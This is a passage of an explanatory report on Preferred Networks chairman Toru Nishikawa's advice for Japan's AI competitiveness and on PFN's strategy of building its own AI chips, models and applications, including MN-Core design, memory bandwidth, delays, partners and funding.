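Little of this is a change of mind for Nishikawa. The 2023 slides already used materials and computer graphics as examples, and PFN had built its business on machinery since its early years. The argument about programmers is new. The language of catching up is also new, though NIRA's questions invited an answer about being behind. In 2017 he had said Japan had a good chance of winning in automotive chips. His optimism in 2025 does not reverse an earlier view, because he had never said before ChatGPT that Japan could not compete.

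### His statements as chairman

Nishikawa has said little in public about Japan's position since he became chairman of Preferred Networks in November 2025. In the company's announcement of the change, he promised to use contacts inside and outside the company to help it make quick decisions as technology changes, and to "build a company that leads the world through innovation". He had expressed similar ambitions for the company before ChatGPT, and he did not mention the United States or China.

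The Co-Founders' Message, which he and Okanohara signed jointly after the change, begins with the exponential improvement of computers, the same trend he had accused Japan of underestimating. The founders explain why one company should work on applications, models, computing infrastructure and chips together, and again do not compare countries. In his comment on becoming chief executive, Okanohara commits PFN to growing all of these businesses in parallel.

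## Can making chips, models and applications together help Japan compete?

Making chips, models and applications together might help Japan compete in a few markets, such as robots and defence, but Nishikawa does not appear to have recommended it to the whole country. This approach is called vertical integration, which means that one company develops several successive layers of a product. PFN develops AI chips, computing infrastructure, foundation models and applications. Nishikawa did not mention this approach when he gave Japan advice on competitiveness in 2025. It appears only in the short biography that NIRA printed under his interview, as a description of PFN.

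### His advice for Japan

Nishikawa advised combining machinery, chemistry and entertainment with AI, partly because Japan has limited resources. Limited resources are a reason to build on a few strengths rather than compete with American companies in chips, data centres, models and applications all at once. Although he urged Japan in 2017 to develop processors for deep learning, he did not suggest that the same companies should also build models and applications.

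PFN has some good examples of what he recommends. According to Preferred Networks' *Milestones and Awards*, its AI began running a crude oil unit at an ENEOS refinery in May 2024. Okanohara's April 2026 slides report that more than 150 organisations use PFN's atomic simulator, Matlantis, and that PFN's Kachaka robot has 48% of Japan's market for autonomous transport robots. PFN looks weaker in entertainment, where it closed its anime character generator to consumers in June 2025 and its manga-colouring tool a month later.

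A refinery can use this kind of software whether it runs on PFN's chips or Nvidia's, so Japan could follow Nishikawa's advice without making AI chips.

The advice also suits PFN's shareholders, so Nishikawa was not a neutral adviser, though it may still be good advice. Preferred Networks' *Company Factsheet* (2026) lists 22 investors, including Fanuc, Hitachi and Toyota in machinery, Shin-Etsu Chemical, and the entertainment companies Kodansha and Toei Animation.

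### How PFN's chips work

PFN's founders, Nishikawa and Okanohara, argue that vertical integration helps their company because working on applications and models lets it anticipate what future computers will have to do, and so design better chips and infrastructure. This foresight matters because chips take years to develop. PFN started work on its L1000 chip in 2024 and plans to sell it in 2027, so its engineers had to guess what models would need three years later.

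MN-Core takes advantage of how predictable AI computation is. Ordinary programs constantly branch between paths, so a general-purpose processor devotes much of its area to circuits that select what to run next and which data to keep nearby. An AI model mostly performs standard operations in an order that software can work out beforehand. PFN engineers Nakamura and Kawata (2026) explain in *The Making of AI Chips* that MN-Core therefore leaves out many of the control circuits and has no data cache, which makes more room for arithmetic units. A compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, plans the movement of data in advance. One instruction drives 1,024 matrix units at once.

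The design saves power because it has fewer control circuits to supply and can add up results while moving them, which removes a separate step. The software can also predict when a heavy calculation will start and smooth out the surge in current, so designers can leave a smaller safety margin.

The newer L series, which includes the L1000, is for inference and adds stacked memory. A chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, so memory bandwidth (the amount of data the chip can read per second) often limits how fast the model can answer. If a model occupies 8 GB and the chip reads all of it once per token, a bandwidth of 1 TB/s allows at most 125 tokens per second, and 10 TB/s allows at most 1,250.

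GPUs for AI usually have their memory beside the processor. PFN stacks DRAM, a relatively cheap kind of memory, directly on top of the processor, with connections across the whole surface. DRAM tolerates heat poorly, and according to Okanohara's slides, stacking is possible only because MN-Core's logic uses so little power. Moving work into software saves power and so makes the faster memory possible, which is the best technical argument for designing the chip and its software together.

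Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *PFN、米MangoBoostとAI推論で基本合意* (2026) gives PFN's provisional figures for the L1000 as 128 GB of memory and more than 40 TB/s of memory bandwidth. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, would fit in that memory and could produce up to about 570 tokens a second for one user. Nvidia's B200, with about 8 TB/s, could produce up to about 114. But Nvidia will have newer chips on sale by 2027.

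The advantage also shrinks when many people use a model at the same time. A chip can read the parameters once and use them to produce a token for each of dozens of users, so arithmetic speed matters more in a busy cloud service. Stacked memory helps most when a single person or machine needs a fast answer.

PFN's record of anticipating workloads is mixed. It began developing an AI chip early, in 2016. However, Preferred Networks' *PFN Starts Joint Research with Toyota’s Frontier Research Center* (2026) puts the L series' memory bandwidth at 50 times that of MN-Core 2, which PFN began testing in 2023, so MN-Core 2 was poorly suited to large language models. PFN started the L series only in 2024, after ChatGPT had made the demand obvious. Nvidia also trains its own models and sells to most large AI developers, so it probably knows at least as much about future workloads as PFN does.

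### Materials for better chips

Nishikawa's example of AI finding materials that improve AI chips connects his advice for Japan with the strategy of Preferred Networks (PFN). In a 2024 advertisement, PFN said that its chips ran Matlantis simulations more than five times as fast as a GPU. In September 2026, it announced a speedup of up to four times for crystals in battery materials, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. A PFN chip could help discover a material that goes into a later chip. Tokyo Electron, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and the materials company Resonac use Matlantis.

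Nishikawa did not name a material that had completed this loop. Even if one did, PFN could not keep the benefit to itself. TSMC made PFN's first two chips and also makes Nvidia's, so a better material could improve both. Japan would still benefit, since its materials companies would earn money whichever chip sold better. The example therefore supports Nishikawa's advice to Japan better than it supports PFN's decision to design chips.

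### Competing with Nvidia

Apparently in late 2023, Nishikawa gave Reuters two practical reasons for designing chips. *Japan startup Preferred Networks designs own AI chips to beat bottleneck*, by Nussey and Uranaka, quotes him as saying that PFN needed to "optimise energy consumption and minimise procurement risk", because either problem could make its business hard to sustain. He had already made the energy argument in his 2017 slides. The supply argument was timely because companies everywhere were scrambling for Nvidia's chips.

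Designing its own chips frees PFN from Nvidia's prices and waiting lists, but it still needs another company to make them. TSMC, which has manufactured chips for PFN, also supplies Nvidia, a far bigger customer. PFN has since diversified its suppliers. TelecomLead's *Samsung wins AI chip contract from Preferred Networks* reports that PFN placed the first order Samsung has disclosed for its 2-nanometre process. Okanohara's slides also list a basic agreement with Rapidus, a new Japanese chip manufacturer, and Sakura Internet, a data-centre company, to provide domestic AI infrastructure. The agreement could eventually bring production of PFN's chips to Japan, but the chip it covers is still being planned.

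Nishikawa wants to do much more than secure PFN's own supply. Fan and Howarth reported in *Sayonara Nvidia* in February 2024 that he called Nvidia the company's main rival. In a 2025 CNBC interview carried by NBC San Diego, he acknowledged that Nvidia's strategy had worked well so far but said its GPU design was not yet "optimal". PFN was creating more advanced processors to gain an advantage. He also said that "there are limits to what we can do in Japan alone", because the global market is much bigger.

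He was right about the size of the market, but selling abroad makes PFN's task harder. Some Japanese customers will pay extra for a domestic supplier. PFN would not be a domestic supplier to a buyer in Germany or Brazil, so it would have to win on price or performance.

### Results so far

PFN's clearest success is in energy efficiency. MN-3, a supercomputer built around the first MN-Core, topped the Green500 ranking in June 2020, June 2021 and November 2021. ANI's *New startups in Japan seek to challenge dominance of biggest chip maker* (2023), drawing on an NHK World programme, reports that Nishikawa said in February 2023 that this had given the company "a really big boost". He credited the flexibility of a small company.

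The ranking is a real achievement, but it measures a standard scientific calculation in double precision, a more exact kind of arithmetic than most AI needs. The specifications that the PFN engineer Nomura (2026), in *MN-Core HPCSDKのご紹介*, gives for the first two chips allow a comparison:

| | MN-Core | MN-Core 2 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC manufacturing process | 12 nm | 7 nm |
| Power | 500 W | 322 W |
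| Half precision, common in AI (billion calculations a second per watt) | 1,000 | 1,192 |
| Double precision (same unit) | 66 | 37 |

MN-Core 2's efficiency on AI arithmetic improved by only about a fifth, despite a much newer manufacturing process. Nvidia's H100, which uses a still newer process, reaches about 1,400 on the same measure, based on its published specifications. PFN therefore seems to have lost its lead in peak efficiency by the time MN-Core 2 went on sale, though a chip with a lower peak can be more efficient in practice if it keeps its arithmetic units busier.

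The schedule has also slipped. In November 2024, the PFN executive Masaaki Fukuda said in *3rd Grand Canvas* that the L1000 was due in 2026. By mid-2025, the date had moved to 2027. In May 2026, Nakamura and Kawata still gave 2027 for its successor, the L2000, but PFN's product site now gives 2028, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Such delays are common in chip development, but they hurt a challenger more than a market leader because the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

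Reuters reported that PFN planned to sell computing power by 2027, and PFN beat that target by launching a cloud service running on MN-Core 2 in October 2024. Mitsubishi Corporation's *PFN, MC and IIJ to Establish Joint Venture Preferred Computing Infrastructure* (2024) describes a joint venture between PFN, Mitsubishi and the internet provider IIJ to run the service.

PFN's later language models have depended on Nvidia for training, as the first did. Yuta Hirokawa's *フルスクラッチ LLM「PLaMo™」の事前学習を支える技術* lists H100 GPUs on Google Cloud for PLaMo-100B and in PFN's own cluster for PLaMo 2. This means PFN's chips and language models have been less integrated than the company's descriptions of itself suggest, though it does not count against the L series, which is not meant for training. A better test will be how cheaply and quickly PFN can run PLaMo on the L1000.

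Sales figures would be the most useful evidence, but the factsheet gives no revenue. Without them, it is hard to tell how much outside customers pay for PFN's chips, or whether chips and models earn more together than they would separately.

### Software and scale

Nvidia's lead in software may be harder to overcome than its lead in hardware. Most AI developers already write for its GPUs, and nearly every tool supports them. According to Nakamura and Kawata, engineers moving a program to MN-Core rewrite the Python code, add operations that the compiler lacks, and sometimes change the algorithm to suit the chip. The compiler can fail to find a workable schedule. Because PFN builds the whole stack, a fault could lie in any layer, and reproducing a single bug can take a whole day.

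MN-Core's design makes this problem worse, because the chip relies on software for work that other processors do in hardware. Vertical integration helps, since one company can fix the chip, the compiler and the model. But PFN has lost a software contest before, when it gave up its Chainer framework for PyTorch, which had many more users.

Inference should be easier than training in this respect. Many customers want to run a few popular models, and PFN can adapt those itself. A customer who uses a model through an online service may never know which chip it runs on.

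Scale is a more basic objection. Suppose a chip costs 30 billion yen to design. The design cost per chip is 3 million yen if the company sells 10,000, but only 30,000 yen if it sells a million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can spread the cost of their own chips across enormous cloud businesses, so their success with vertical integration does not show that a company of about 450 people can repeat it.

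Okanohara gives a good reason for Japan to try anyway. In his rough estimate, AI chips account for 28% of what customers pay for AI services, more than any other item, and their sellers keep 80% to 90% of the price as gross margin. If he is right, a Japanese company that designs chips could keep much of that money in the country even when a foreign factory makes them. But Nvidia earns such margins because it dominates the market. PFN would probably have to charge much less to win customers, and it has fewer sales to spread its costs over.

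### Partners and money

PFN now shares much of the work with other companies. SEMIFIVE, a South Korean chip design company, is helping to develop the L2000, and Samsung will supply the manufacturing technology (SEMIFIVE, 2026). In October 2026 NEDO selected PFN and Tenstorrent, an American AI chip company, for a five-year project. PFN will develop the AI part with stacked memory, Tenstorrent will develop the general-purpose processor, and the two companies will work together to combine them (Preferred Networks, *PFN and Tenstorrent Selected for NEDO Project*, 2026).

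In November PFN signed a memorandum with another American company, MangoBoost, to test L-series chips alongside GPUs. The tests will start in simulation and move to real hardware once L1000 samples are available. If they go well, PFN could sell its chips to customers who keep their Nvidia hardware, which is a more realistic goal than replacing it.

The largest recent commitment is from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which makes power plants, aircraft and defence equipment. It agreed on 31 August 2026 to invest 10 billion yen in Preferred Networks (PFN) if PFN's shareholders approve, according to PFN's *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結* (2026). The two companies plan to develop AI for infrastructure and national security.

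This is a small sum for AI chips. The American chipmaker Cerebras, which also tackles the memory problem, planned to raise dozens of times as much, $3.4 billion, when it went public, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems sets terms for $3.4 billion IPO* (2026).

PFN wants to list its own shares for the same reason. Okanohara told CNBC in 2025 that PFN would need huge funds when it introduced its hardware to the world, and he expected a listing in about three to five years. *Preferred Networks eyes an IPO* (Hsiao, 2026) explains that the main expense of an AI chip has shifted from designing it to manufacturing it in volume. Public investors will also expect the sales figures that are now missing.

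### Choosing where to compete

Masaaki Taira, a former digital minister, has reportedly advised Japan to avoid competing head-on in large models. This fits Nishikawa's advice to build on existing strengths, and the costs support it. Okanohara estimates that a leading model costs tens to hundreds of billions of yen, with no guarantee that it will even match the free ones. PFN already partly follows this advice by making smaller models for translation and finance.

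PFN could avoid that contest and still make chips. The L1000 could run either PLaMo or an open model from Alibaba, so PFN's hardware could succeed even if its general models did not. But this also weakens the case for one company making both chips and models.

Defence is a better reason to make chips, models and applications together, because a government may want control over every layer and accept a higher price. Japan's defence procurement agency is helping to fund the L2000. But Japan has only partial control over a chip that relies on a South Korean design partner and Samsung's manufacturing technology.

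Robots are probably PFN's best chance. A robot often needs a response faster than a distant data centre can provide one, and its chip would serve only that robot rather than dozens of users, so it would benefit fully from fast memory. Robots also have limited power. Japan already has strong robot makers with data and customers. Hiroshi Bito of Toyota's Frontier Research Center, which began joint research with PFN in June 2026, expects that designing processors and algorithms together will become critically important as robots' AI grows more complex. The centre plans to test robots with L-series chips in real environments after shipments begin in 2027.
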